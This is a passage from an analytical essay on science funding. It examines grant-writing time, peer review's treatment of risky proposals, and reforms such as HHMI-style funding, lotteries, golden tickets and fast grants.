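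The best-known estimate of the time lost comes from Australia. Herbert, Barnett and colleagues surveyed applicants to the country's main medical research funder for *On the Time Spent Preparing Grant Proposals* (2013). New proposals took an average of 38 working days and resubmitted ones 28, with an overall average of 34. The 3,727 proposals in a single round therefore took about 550 working years, and roughly four in five were rejected. Scientists who spent longer on a proposal were no more likely to get funding.

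When one in five proposals succeeded, applicants collectively spent about 170 working days for each grant awarded. Success rates have since fallen, and in 2025 they were under 13 percent in one major Australian scheme and 8.1 percent in another. If a proposal still takes 34 working days, a rate of 8.1 percent means about 420 working days per grant, or nearly two years of one person's work.

The Australian figure of 38 days per proposal is a poor guide to American applicants, though Mosley and colleagues use it to describe them. The median investigator in the 2018 American survey had submitted six proposals in the previous year, which at 38 days each would take 228 days, a whole working year. American proposals must be quicker to write, or co-authors must share the work. American professors who fundraise expect to spend seven hours a week on it, and this is a better guide. It comes to around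 40 working days a year for all their applications.

### Is a proposal worth anything if it fails?

Writing a proposal requires a scientist to read the literature, design experiments and look for flaws in the plan. Scientists would do some of this work even if they weren't applying for grants. In the 2018 survey, investigators judged that 38 percent of the time they spent on proposals contributed directly to their scholarship. Myers treats that as a minimum, since people answering a survey about their administrative burden have a reason to give a low number. But investigators may also overstate how much they learned from time they have already spent.

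Myers used the survey of professors' time to test indirectly whether fundraising is pure waste, in which case professors who do more of it should have less time for research. Among 2,640 professors who did some fundraising, those who planned to spend more time on it did not plan to do noticeably less research, after adjusting for the funding they expected and many other characteristics. Teaching and administration, by contrast, displaced a lot of research.

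A scientist with an exciting idea may spend more time both raising money for it and working on it, which could hide research time lost to fundraising. To get around this, Myers also used differences between fields in how much money an hour of fundraising brings in. He still found no clear loss of research time. But the data are professors' forecasts for their own next five years, and competition for grants may differ between fields for reasons that also affect research. Even if fundraising takes no time from research, that wouldn't prove that proposals are useful, because the hours could come out of evenings and weekends.

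His better argument is that V in the contest model is what a grant is worth to the scientist, and society usually gains far more from a discovery than its discoverer does. Suppose a grant worth 200 days to the winner leads to results worth 2,000 days to everyone. The 180 days spent on applications then equal 9 percent of the benefit to society, rather than 90 percent of the benefit to the winner. If competition also makes the proposals a little better, the gain to society could make up for the lost time. This weakens the claim that grant contests destroy most of the value of science, but it doesn't justify the parts of an application that have no scientific content, such as reformatting the same CV for each agency.

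### What the lost time is worth in years

If all of the 44 percent became active research, research time would rise by a factor of 1 / 0.56, or 1.79. That would offset about 11 years of decline at the long-run rate. This is the most generous figure available, since it assumes that every freed hour goes into research and that none of the lost hours were useful.

There is some evidence that academics put most of the time they save on paperwork into research. In the 1990s, the Federal Demonstration Partnership asked more than 2,500 academics how they had used the time they saved when agencies gave universities more freedom to manage grants. They reported that 90 percent of it went to scholarly activity and 73 percent of that went directly into research, so about two thirds of the time saved went to research. Some expected to soon lose much of that time to ethics and safety paperwork.

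The investigators surveyed in 2012 also estimated how much of their administrative work a skilled assistant could take over. The typical answer was 27 percent, which would cut the loss from 42 to about 31 percent of research time. Investigators in that survey with the fewest regulatory requirements also lost 31 percent, mostly to proposals and reports. The two figures match partly by chance, but they suggest that realistic reductions in regulations and clerical work would recover about a quarter of the lost time without changing the competition for grants.

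| What changes | k | Years gained | Share of the 41-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 44% becomes research | 1.79 | 11 | 16% |
| The same, but 38% of proposal time was already useful | 1.62 | 9 | 13% |
| All 44% is freed, but only two thirds becomes research | 1.52 | 8 | 11% |
| Assistants take over 27% of the burden | 1.20 | 3 | 5% |
| The burden returns from 44% to 42% | 1.04 | Under 1 | 1% |

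Even the estimated gain from assistants is slightly too high, because their salaries would count as additional research effort and offset part of the improvement. Hiring assistants would still be worthwhile wherever one costs much less than a professor.

These figures also assume that a laboratory's output rises in proportion to its leader's research time. The surveys cover only the leader, but in many fields students, postdocs and technicians do most of the experiments, so doubling the leader's hours at the bench wouldn't double the laboratory's output. The extra time might still matter more than its share of the laboratory's total hours if the main shortage is of the leader's time to decide which experiments to run, but nobody has measured this effect well enough to quantify it.

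Paperwork does worse on the test of timing than on the test of size. The first and last surveys were 13 years apart, long enough for research productivity to halve. Over that period, the share of time available for active research fell from about 58 to 56 percent, which explains only about 5 percent of one halving even if the whole drop was real. The burden may have grown faster before 2005, when nobody was measuring it in the same way. Most of the present loss must have appeared since the 1930s, when federal research grants hardly existed. But its contribution to the fall in productivity can't be larger than the 16 percent in the first row unless the true loss is much greater than investigators report.

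The direct effect on the whole economy is even smaller. If federally funded university research produced 6 percent of the country's useful research, in line with its share of spending, freeing every lost hour would raise its output by 79 percent but the national total by less than 5 percent, and the ordinary decline would cancel that gain within a year. Even if it produced a quarter, the national total would rise by only a fifth, which the decline would cancel in three to four years.

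## Whether grant panels reject risky ideas

Paperwork reduces the time scientists have for research, and cautious grant panels could make the remaining time less valuable. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) found surprisingly little evidence that panels turn down the ideas most likely to lead to breakthroughs. Many scientists think it obvious that panels do this, and the paper mentions complaints in newspapers, congressional testimony and *Nature*.

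### How a panel reaches a score

NIH has about 200 standing panels, called study sections. In the decades that researchers have studied, reviewers scored each proposal on its significance, innovation, approach, investigator and institution. They then gave it an overall score, but NIH had no formula for deriving that from the separate scores. Bento (2025) points out in *Bias in Grant Peer Review* that the overall score mixes up the size of a possible discovery with the chance of making it.

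NIH averaged the panel members' overall scores for each proposal and converted the average into a percentile, which ranked the proposal against others the same panel had reviewed. NIH's institutes then funded proposals roughly in order, starting with the lowest percentiles, which were the best, until the money ran out. In 2013, they funded 14 percent of applications.

Suppose five reviewers score two proposals from 1 to 10, with 10 the best:

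| | Scores | Average | Average without the lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal A | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Proposal B | 10, 10, 10, 5, 3 | 7.6 | 8.75 |

A funder that can afford every proposal scoring above 7.5 funds both A and B. If its budget shrinks and the cutoff rises to 7.9, it funds only A, although no reviewer thinks A is outstanding and three think B is nearly perfect. If the funder dropped each proposal's lowest score, B would rank above A.

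Part of the problem is that the scale stops at 10, so a reviewer who thinks B has a one in ten chance of curing a disease can't give it a 100 to offset a colleague's 3. Bento designed a trial of a different form, on which reviewers list a project's possible outcomes and give each one a value and a probability before scoring the project in the usual way. The trial was planned to cover 532 pairs of reviewers and proposals. But the values on the new form also stop at 10. The form also goes to whichever reviewer joins last, so any difference in scores might come from the kind of person who replies late.

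Averaging scores doesn't always hurt a proposal that divides people. If three in five experts would give B a 10, three panelists picked at random will all be enthusiasts about 22 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), and B will then easily beat A. Discussion probably removes much of this luck. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite a field experiment suggesting that colleagues' criticism lowers reviewers' scores more than colleagues' praise raises them.

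### Novel, risky and uncertain

A novel project combines ideas in a way that nobody has tried, while a risky one has a high chance of failing. Novelty and risk often go together, but not always. When Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed in 1984 that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, they contradicted decades of medical opinion, but the idea was fairly easy to test. Marshall swallowed the bacteria and developed gastritis. By contrast, the scientists who raced to make insulin with engineered DNA in the late 1970s used existing techniques, but they faced the risk that the protein wouldn't fold properly or that a rival laboratory would finish first.

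A project is uncertain if nobody can say with much confidence how likely it is to work or how much it would be worth.

Novelty is the easiest of these to measure. Librarians tag biomedical papers with terms from a fixed list, and one novelty score is the percentage of a paper's pairs of terms that have never appeared together in an earlier paper. A paper with 12 terms has 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs, so if 6 of them are new, it scores 9 percent. Other researchers call a paper novel if it cites two journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Ke, Pan and Mao (2025), in *The geography of novel and atypical research*, stress that novelty is fixed when scientists write a paper, whereas citations depend on how other people respond to it. A novelty score therefore doesn't measure whether a combination is any good.

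Researchers can't read risk directly from a text, so they usually infer it from results. For example, a project that produced both a famous paper and one that nobody cited was probably risky. Nobody has a direct measure of uncertainty either, so Azoulay and Greenblatt use new investigators and highly novel topics as proxies, because reviewers have less information about them.

### What reviewers do with new ideas

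*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports the cleanest experiment, a real competition for research ideas on endocrine disease at an American medical school. The best 12 entries won $2,500 each and a better chance at a share of $1 million in seed grants. The organisers randomly assigned each of 142 reviewers 15 of the 150 proposals to score. The reviewers didn't know who had written the proposals and never discussed them with one another.

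Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. The gap between the closest and most distant proposals was about one point out of ten, and it can be read as causal because reviewers were assigned at random. Highly novel proposals also got lower scores, but this evidence is weaker because novelty can't be assigned at random. The researchers had to adjust for the author's record, the topic and the format, and they had that information for only 689 of the 2,130 scores. At about 14 reviewers per proposal, those scores come from roughly 50 proposals. Most of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth, or perhaps ten proposals. Among the less novel proposals, those with a little more novelty scored higher.

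The experiment also casts doubt on the averaging argument. Reviewers gave the most novel proposals lower scores but disagreed about them no more than about the others. Each reviewer scored alone, with no committee pressing for consensus. If this is typical, dropping the lowest score won't help novel proposals much, because they lack enthusiastic reviewers.

Some of those ideas may have deserved their low scores, since people have often left a combination untried for a good reason. Boudreau and colleagues couldn't observe how the projects would have turned out, and they accept that the most novel proposals may have had worse prospects.

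The European Union founded the European Research Council (ERC) in 2007 to support "high-risk/high-gain" research, so its panels should be the least likely to penalize risky ideas. Each panel of about 12 to 16 scientists first reads a short proposal and a CV from each applicant, and lets through a little over a fifth of them. The panel then reads the full proposals, consults outside experts and funds about half of the remaining applicants. Panel members usually discuss disagreements until they reach a consensus. One member warned people not to take the "high-risk/high-gain" slogan too literally or "forget the feasibility aspects".

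In *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research*, Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2025) studied applications to the ERC between 2007 and 2013. They couldn't see the proposals or the scores, so they judged the applicants by their earlier papers. An applicant counted as highly novel if at least one paper from the previous five years was in the top 1 percent of its field for new and distant combinations of journals. They used a similar rule for highly cited applicants. Their 2022 working paper, *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, treated the journal-combination measure as a proxy for risk. The published version calls it novelty, which is more accurate.

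Raw success rates showed no strong bias. But highly novel applicants were also more likely to have a highly cited paper, which panels like a great deal, and this hid the penalty. It appeared when Veugelers and colleagues compared 8,688 applicants while adjusting for citations, number of papers, field and career stage. If an applicant with neither kind of paper had a 10 percent chance of a grant, their estimates would imply these chances for the others:

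| Papers in the previous five years | Chance of a grant |
|---|---|
| Neither highly novel nor highly cited | 10% |
| Highly novel only | 7% |
| Highly cited only | 20% |
| Both | 15% |

A highly novel record lowered either group's chances by about a quarter. The penalty was larger for early-career applicants and for those outside the top institutions. It was smaller when Veugelers and colleagues widened their definition of highly novel work to the top 5 percent of papers, so panels may object mainly to extreme novelty. Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin (2021), in *Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?*, found much the same in a Swiss funding programme, where novel scientists were more likely to apply but got lower ratings and fewer grants.

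Rejection may also have made applicants' later work less novel. Early-career applicants who failed in the ERC's final round became less likely to publish highly novel papers, while those who won grants became slightly more likely to. Veugelers and colleagues cautiously suggest that the rejected applicants had learned that novelty isn't rewarded. But they may simply have had less money to try things with, and the effect disappears under the 5 percent definition. If the suggestion is right, this effect could matter more than the rejections themselves, because reforming panels wouldn't help ideas that nobody submits.

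### Risk and the renewal of grants

Azoulay and Greenblatt come closest to measuring risk itself. They examined 103,164 funding periods of R01 and equivalent grants between 1980 and 2015, and looked at whether NIH renewed each grant at the end. It renewed 45 percent of them. They used four signs of risk, all based on the papers that came out of the grant, and compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth:

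| Sign of risk | How they measured it | Drop in the renewal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hits and flops | Gap between the grant's most and least cited papers | 9.5 points (20.5%) |
| Disruption | The grant's best score on the disruption index | 11.1 points (24.4%) |
| Changing direction | Share of keyword pairs new to the scientist | 6.9 points (15.2%) |
| Standing apart | Share of keyword pairs that nobody else with a grant from the same panel used | 4.0 points (9.5%) |

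The largest drop depends on the disputed disruption index, but the other three measures also show drops. Azoulay and Greenblatt think the true penalty is larger, because they could study only projects that had already won a grant.

Novel work did better than average at renewal, by about as much as risky work did worse. This seems to contradict the ERC and medical school results, but the studies define novelty differently. Azoulay and Greenblatt counted a pair of keywords as novel for three years after it first appeared, so a fashionable new topic would qualify. Boudreau and colleagues counted only pairs that had never appeared before. Panels may like new topics that other scientists have already taken up but distrust ideas nobody has tried.

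Packalen and Bhattacharya (2020), in *NIH funding and the pursuit of edge science*, found a pattern consistent with grant panels rejecting risky ideas. According to a summary by ASAHP, an association of health profession schools, they analysed more than 24 million biomedical papers and found that NIH supported papers on newer ideas more often than papers on old ones, but with a delay. It supported papers on the very latest ideas less often than papers on ideas that had been around for longer.

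The renewal figures are correlations. Panels see the results of the first grant before they decide on the second, so they may be penalising failure rather than risk. A scientist who tries something unusual and gets poor results *should* find it harder to renew a grant. The best evidence against this explanation is that scientists who changed direction had a lower chance of renewal even when they had planned the change in their original proposals and the panel had approved it.

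Even if panels do penalize risky ideas, the penalty might be appropriate. Scientists tend to be overconfident about their own projects, and a funder can reasonably be cautious in its main programme if it funds risky work elsewhere. NIH has special awards for high-risk research, but in 2021 it made only 106 of them, equal to 1.4 percent of the number of R01-type grants.

Azoulay and Greenblatt give two reasons to think that panels penalize risk too heavily. First, the penalty for changing direction or differing from other research was larger in more novel areas, where reviewers know least about a project's potential value and exploration should be most useful. Second, among renewed grants, the riskier ones generally led to papers cited by more patents, as we would expect if risky projects had to be better to pass.

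The patent result is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. If panels hold every project to the same standard but risky projects vary more in quality, more of the risky projects that pass will pass by a wide margin. Their average quality will then be higher even without bias. A fair test would compare projects that only just passed. The larger penalty in novel areas is better evidence, though it appeared on only two of the four measures.

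### Can panels recognise good science?

Defenders of panels can point to evidence that their scores predict how much a grant will produce. Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* is an annotated edition of the best-known test, by Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015). They compared the scores of 137,215 R01 grants from 1980 to 2008 with each grant's later output. A score one standard deviation worse, or about 10 percentile points, was associated with 15 percent fewer citations and 19 percent fewer high-impact papers. This held even among applicants with similar publication records, experience and institutions, so reviewers were learning something from the proposals that wasn't in the CVs. The relationship was steepest among the best-scored proposals.

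*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the data and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The reanalysis covered only the 102,740 grants with percentiles of 20 or better, because NIH now rarely funds grants with worse scores. Within this group, scores explained about 1 percent of the variation in citations. If a funder could pay for only half of these grants and chose them by score, a grant in the more-cited half would have a 58 percent chance of being funded, compared with 50 percent if the funder chose at random. Of the grants with a perfect percentile of zero, 17 percent produced no citations.

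The 15 percent difference in citations and the small share of variation that scores explain are almost the same result. The average grant in Li and Agha's data earned 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574 because a few grants earned thousands. A 15 percent difference is about 44 citations. Dividing 44 by 574 gives a correlation of about 0.08, and squaring that shows that scores explain about 0.6 percent of the variation. Panels' scores therefore predict citations only slightly better than chance. This small advantage adds up over thousands of grants, but it is almost useless for choosing between two strong proposals near the funding line, which is why Fang and colleagues suggest a lottery for those.

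Neither analysis can settle whether panels reject risky ideas, because both cover only grants that NIH funded. A partial exception is the roughly 1 percent of grants with percentiles worse than 50, which NIH staff almost certainly chose despite the panel's scores. In this group, worse scores went with more citations. Li and Agha conclude that when staff overrule a panel, they tend to find proposals that are better than their scores suggest. The staff might not do as well if they overruled panels routinely.

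### How much caution could cost

The direct loss from panels' caution is probably small. Suppose panels deny the riskiest tenth of projects a fifth of the grants they deserve and fund ordinary projects instead, and each risky project is worth ten ordinary ones. With fair panels, the average grant would be worth 0.10 × 10 + 0.90 = 1.90 ordinary projects. With cautious panels, it is worth 0.08 × 10 + 0.92 = 1.72. Removing the caution would therefore raise output by about 10%, which offsets a little under two years of decline. Even if the riskiest tenth produced everything of value, output would rise by 25%, which offsets four years of decline.

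The loss could be much larger if scientists don't propose their risky ideas. If they now put 10 percent of their projects into such work, but would put in 30 percent under bolder panels, the factor would be 3.70 / 1.90 = 1.95, worth between 12 and 13 years. But this assumes the extra projects would be as good as the risky ones scientists already pursue, and scientists probably propose their best risky ideas first. Nobody has measured how many good ideas they hold back. The nearest thing to evidence comes from the ERC's rejected applicants, who are one group at one funder.

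### Cautious, or more cautious than before?

Panels' caution could explain a continuing decline only if panels had become steadily more cautious. The best evidence that this happened is in an earlier version of the study of new ideas. *Does the NIH Fund Edge Science?* (Packalen and Bhattacharya, 2018) found that over several decades NIH had become less likely to support work on the most recent advances.

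It isn't clear that panels caused this. NIH can fund only what scientists propose. *Encouraging edge science through NIH funding practices*, a policy brief on the research, mentions other studies in which scientists in general were less open to the newest ideas in the 2000s than in the 1990s. If those studies are right, panels may only have followed their fields. NIH also prefers to fund work based on basic science, and Packalen and Bhattacharya found that its overall preference for novelty would vanish if it funded basic and clinical work at the same rate. A shift in new ideas between basic and clinical work could therefore look like a change in NIH's attitude toward novelty.

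SIEPR, the Stanford institute behind the brief, says flatly that a growing body of research finds panels becoming more conservative. It cites Li and Agha as part of this research, but they tested whether panels' scores predict results, not whether panels have become more conservative.

Azoulay and Greenblatt found that the penalty for risk stayed roughly stable between 1980 and 2015, though they advise caution about the trend because NIH's policies also changed. This finding counts against the theory that low success rates make panels timid, because competition for R01 grants grew over those years and the penalty should have grown with it. In *New Science's Report on the NSF*, which draws on dozens of conversations with scientists, Faherty (2026) calls the National Science Foundation's choices overly conservative, but also reports that neither the NSF nor NIH has changed much in more than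 thirty years.

Azoulay and Greenblatt measure the penalty for risky projects in percentage points, so a stable penalty could still have grown relative to the renewal rate, which had fallen to 36 percent by 2015. If the rate was about 50 percent in 1980, a constant gap of 10 points would have grown from 20 percent of the rate to 28 percent. Even if all valuable research came from the riskiest projects, that increase would have lowered output by only 10 percent in 35 years. At its long-run rate of decline, research productivity fell by more than 80 percent over the same period.

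## What happened when funders changed the rules

If funding rules hold scientists back, a funder that changes them should get more research for its money. Several funders have changed theirs, but few did it in a way that would show whether the change worked. Franzoni and Veugelers (2025), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, a review they updated in January 2026, go through the main reforms and report no randomised experiment that measured a reform's effect on research output. The evidence that does exist varies a lot in quality:

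| Reform | What changes | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Funding people, not projects | Scientists get years of support and can change direction | Their later papers, compared with those of similar scientists |
| Larger or longer grants | Scientists get more money or more time per grant | A randomised experiment with imaginary grants |
| Partial lotteries | The funder draws winners from the proposals that pass a quality check | Simulations, and changes in who applies |
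| Golden tickets | One reviewer can secure funding for a proposal | Simulations, and interviews with winners |
| Fast grants | The funder decides within days or weeks | Recipients' own reports |
| Narrative CVs | Applicants describe a few results and don't list every paper | None yet |

People have mostly argued for two other ideas rather than tested them. Panels could choose a balanced portfolio of safe and risky projects, but they would have to reject some good proposals to keep the balance. Funders could release money in stages as a project meets its milestones. Franzoni and Veugelers think this suits projects that can start small, which rules out much of natural science because the equipment is expensive from the start.

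### Funding people instead of projects

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) describes how the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked NIH in 1980 to fund three projects. Reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. NIH gave him the grant and advised him to drop the third project. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway, and it won him a share of the 2007 Nobel Prize. Capecchi later wrote that NIH would have stopped funding him if he hadn't got strong results in time.

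The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder, tries to make such gambles safer. Its terms differ from those of an R01 in several ways at once:

| | NIH R01 | HHMI |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Usually three to five years | Five years, usually renewed at least once |
| Purpose | A specified project | Whatever the scientist decides to work on |
| First review | As strict as later ones | Lenient |
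| After a failed renewal | The money stops | Two more years of support while the scientist looks for other funding |
| Feedback | Written comments of varying quality | Detailed advice from leading scientists |

HHMI did review investigators more leniently the first time. It dropped 15.5 percent of those in the study after their first term and 28 percent of the remainder after their second, and a scientist's publication record predicted only the second decision.

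HHMI picks scientists who are already highly successful, so comparing them with ordinary NIH scientists would be unfair. Azoulay and colleagues instead compared 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields. The prizes were small, so the winners still needed NIH grants. But the HHMI scientists already averaged 8.5 papers among the most-cited 1 percent before their appointment, compared with 3.7 for the prize winners. To correct for this, the researchers used each scientist's record to estimate their chance of an HHMI appointment, gave more weight to prize winners with a higher chance, and dropped 49 scientists who had no good counterpart in the other group. They then compared how much each group's output changed.

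After appointment, HHMI investigators published 39 percent more papers than the comparison group. They published 55 percent more papers in the top 5 percent by citations, and 97 percent more in the top 1 percent. The last figure is uncertain because there were so few scientists. Its standard error implies a range of about 23 to 215 percent, and a simpler before-and-after comparison gives 44 percent. The two groups stayed level for about three years, and the HHMI investigators pulled ahead only after four or five.

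They also published about a third more flops, meaning papers that did worse than anything they had published before. Azoulay and colleagues treat this as a sign of bolder research, since a funder that merely picked rising stars shouldn't produce more failures. But by the same method, the investigators published about 26 percent more papers overall, so the share that flopped hardly rose. Better evidence of bolder research is that the investigators changed topics more than the prize winners did, judging by the keywords on their papers.

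Selection could still explain part of the gain. HHMI's judges may have noticed promise that didn't show in a publication record. The best comparison group would have been the candidates who narrowly missed out, but the researchers had no data on them. Universities nominate the candidates, so the investigators didn't select themselves out of a desire for more freedom, but talented students may have chosen to join their laboratories. The 73 HHMI investigators trained 83 future winners of early-career prizes, while the 393 scientists in the comparison group trained 90.

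### More money or more time?

HHMI changes so many terms at once that its results can't show which ones matter. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, tried to separate the effect of a grant's size from the effect of its length. They asked 4,175 American professors to imagine receiving a grant of between $100,000 and $2 million that lasted between two and ten years, with both numbers chosen at random. Each professor then picked, from a list of five, the two most important changes the grant would let them make. The most common choices were expanding current projects (61 percent) and taking on riskier projects (53 percent). Only 17 percent chose making their work more accurate.

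Doubling a grant's length lowered the share of professors who chose to work faster by about four percentage points, so some of the hurry in science may come from the need to win the next grant. Longer grants had no clear effect on risk-taking on average. They made tenured professors more willing to take risks but not professors without tenure, probably because a tenure committee will judge the latter long before a ten-year grant runs out. Larger grants made professors slightly less likely to try new directions and more likely to expand what they were already doing. All these effects are small, and Myers and Tham estimate that a realistic change in grants, of 15 to 30 percent, would shift the share choosing a given strategy by only one or two points.

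They also asked how much money professors would give up for a longer grant. The answer was about $57,000 per extra year, or 7 percent of the average grant on offer. Excluding the tenth of respondents most willing to trade lowers the figure to $34,000. Professors would presumably give up more if they felt that short grants were ruining their research.

This is a serious challenge to the idea that longer grants would produce much bolder science, but it doesn't refute the HHMI result. Scientists imagining a single grant would still face the same panels and promotion committees when it ended, whereas HHMI investigators can expect a lenient first review and some protection if they fail. People are also often wrong about what they would do with a windfall.

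### Drawing lots

Funders that use partial lotteries include the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany and the Health Research Council of New Zealand. One argument for lotteries is that chance already affects which applications grant panels fund. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) cites a reanalysis of 2,705 Australian applications, of which 620 won funding. Of those winners, 59 percent would sometimes have lost with different reviewers. Only 9 percent of all applications would have won every time.

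The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, began awarding its small research grants by lottery in 2022. About 60 percent of proposals meet the reviewers' quality threshold, and the Academy picks the winners from those at random. The Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications rose from about 600 a round to more than 1,100. Researchers of Asian heritage won 17 percent of awards, up from 11 percent. The Academy can't yet say whether the research is better, because the grants last up to two years and the trial had run for only three. It has extended the trial to 2028.

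A lottery should reduce the time scientists waste on applications, since polishing a proposal beyond the threshold no longer improves its chances. But lotteries can attract more applicants. If the number of applicants rises from 600 to 1,100, each must spend less than about 55% as much time as before for the total to fall.

Critics object that a draw can reject an excellent proposal and fund a mediocre one. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) makes this point about the usual design, in which every proposal above the threshold has the same chance. Funders can avoid most of the problem by funding the clear winners outright and drawing lots only among proposals too close to rank. This is sensible but unlikely to raise output much by itself. Panel scores predict citations only slightly better than chance, so a draw among good proposals will produce research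 about as good as the panel's choices. Any large gain would have to come from the time saved, or from scientists proposing bolder work because they no longer have to please everyone.

### Golden tickets and runners-up

Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has given each of its reviewers one golden ticket per round since 2017. Kratsios wants American agencies to try this, and the National Science Foundation has proposed trials in its fiscal 2027 budget request.

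The best argument for golden tickets comes from another Danish funder. Franzoni and Veugelers describe a study of ten years of proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, where reviewers score proposals alone before a panel meets. Novel proposals got about the same scores as conventional ones, but after the meetings they were 7 to 9 percent less likely to win funding than conventional proposals with the same average score and budget. If novel ideas lose out in the meeting, a reviewer who can overrule it might save some of them. Simulations by the same research team suggest that golden tickets would do this.

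Wang tested whether a lone enthusiastic reviewer knows something that the average score doesn't reflect. Wang had no results from real golden tickets, so the test used papers submitted to ICLR, a large AI conference that publishes reviewers' scores even for papers it rejects. Many rejected papers later appear elsewhere, so their citations can still be counted.

Wang simulated accepting 10 percent more papers, drawing from 10,625 that the conference had rejected between 2017 and 2024. One rule chose the rejected papers with the highest average scores. Another imitated a golden ticket by choosing papers whose highest score was furthest above their second highest, after adjusting for the average. The papers with the highest averages ranked 6.6 percentile points higher in citations than papers drawn at random. The golden-ticket papers ranked 1.1 points lower, a difference consistent with chance.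 The gap between the two rules was 7.75 points, with a 95 percent interval from 4.35 to 11.09.

Wang also compared 698 pairs of rejected papers. The two papers in each pair were from the same year and had the same average score, but only one had a reviewer who rated it good enough to accept. That paper did better by only 0.17 points, again no different from chance. So for typical papers, a lone high score seems to be mostly noise.

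But golden tickets are supposed to find rare breakthroughs, and an average percentile is a bad way to measure those. Suppose one rule picks ten papers that all land at the 50th percentile. Another picks nine papers at the 20th percentile and one at the 100th that founds a new field. The second rule averages only 28, although most funders would prefer its results. Wang acknowledges that the analysis can't settle what happens at the extreme. A reviewer with only one ticket might also think harder about using it than a conference reviewer does about a score. In addition, Wang could find citation records for only about 70 percent of the rejected papers.

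When the American stimulus act of 2009 gave NIH extra money, its heart, lung and blood institute funded 165 R01 grants that would normally have missed the cut, alongside 458 that met it. According to Wang, the two groups showed no clear difference in citation impact per million dollars. This is a good reason to fund more proposals when there is money for them. It is also mild evidence against blaming the slowdown on panels choosing the wrong proposals, because replacing winners with runners-up of about the same quality would change very little.

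### Fast Grants

In April 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen, the technology executive Patrick Collison and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu started Fast Grants to pay for research on Covid-19. According to the founders' account, *What we learned doing fast grants* (a16z), they gave out the first grants within 48 hours and later ones within two weeks. Recipients had to publish open-access preprints and send a one-paragraph update each month. By comparison, *NIH funding of COVID-19 research in 2020* (2021) found that NIH took an average of 151 days from announcing a Covid funding opportunity to making an award, although that includes the time scientists were given to write their applications.

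Fast Grants raised more than $50 million in 2020 and made more than 260 awards, according to RealKM (2021). *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021), posted on Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, reports a survey of recipients. About a third said the money had sped up their work by a few months, and 64 percent said the work wouldn't have happened without it. One grant went to the Yale team behind SalivaDirect, a successful Covid spit test. The team couldn't get money in time from Yale, despite the university's endowment of more than $30 billion. In addition, 78 percent of recipients said they would change their research "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding however they liked.

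The founders got money to useful projects quickly, but their survey is weak evidence that fast grants raise research productivity. They turned down nearly 4,000 applications before making their first 40 awards, so the recipients were an elite group. People who have just received a grant are also likely to speak well of it. The founders could have learned much more by asking the applicants who narrowly missed out whether their projects went ahead anyway.

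The Federation of American Scientists' *Enabling Faster Funding Timelines in the National Institutes of Health* calls for permanent fast funding at NIH. That makes sense for emergencies, when a few months can save many lives. In ordinary research, the gain from speed alone is small. Even if scientists did nothing useful while they waited, cutting the wait for every grant from 151 days to two weeks would produce a one-off gain, with each discovery coming about four and a half months sooner.

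### If every scientist had the Howard Hughes terms

The evidence for HHMI's gain is the strongest for any of these reforms, because it covers a decade of real output and includes a reasonable comparison group. If useful output rose by the same 97 percent as top papers, the gain would offset almost 13 years of decline and account for 18 percent of the 41-fold fall.

However, HHMI also gives its investigators more money, which counts as extra research effort. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that HHMI investigators publish no more papers per dollar than NIH scientists do. If that also holds after adjusting for who was appointed, 39 percent more papers means at least 39 percent more money. Top papers per dollar then rose by a factor of at most 1.97 / 1.39, or 1.42. That would offset between six and seven years of the fall, or 9 percent of it. If the extra money made little difference, the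 gain from HHMI's terms would be larger, because a funder could offer the same freedom on an ordinary budget, but nobody has tested this.

The gain would probably shrink if every scientist had these terms. Part of HHMI's advantage may come from attracting the best students, and laboratories can't all do that at once. Its investigators are exceptional scientists, and others might do less with the freedom. They also get detailed advice from eminent reviewers, who don't have time to give it to everyone. Azoulay and colleagues raise these last two problems and say their results aren't a criticism of NIH. A funder with a fixed budget that spent 39 percent more on each scientist would also have to support 28 percent fewer of them.

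If half of the 42 percent gain survived, output per dollar would rise by 21 percent in the fields that adopted the terms, offsetting between three and four years of decline. Half is a guess, but not a low one given how little the professors in Myers and Tham's experiment said they would change. If other scientists took as long to pull ahead as the HHMI investigators did, the gain would arrive four or five years after the reform, by which time research productivity would have fallen by about a fifth at its long-run rate.

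## Why scientists get their first independent grant later

Better grant terms help only scientists who have a grant. The average age at which NIH's principal investigators got their first grant rose from 36 in 1980 to 42 in 2008. Kratsios adds that the average age of all principal investigators rose from 39 to 51. He calls this an "incumbency tax" and thinks the long apprenticeship pushes scientists towards safe projects.

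Nearly all of the rise in the age at first grant came before 2008, although he writes that it has risen consistently for four decades. The average was 42.6 in fiscal 2007 (NIH, 2008) and 43.1 in 2025, when the median was 42 (NIH, *Age at First R01-Equivalent Award Remains Stable Since FY21*, 2026). *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (2008) mentions projections of a much larger rise, to an average of 48 or even 54 by 2016. The plateau looks slightly better than it is because NIH's figures include several awards aimed at younger researchers. First-time winners of the R01 itself averaged 44.1 in 2025.

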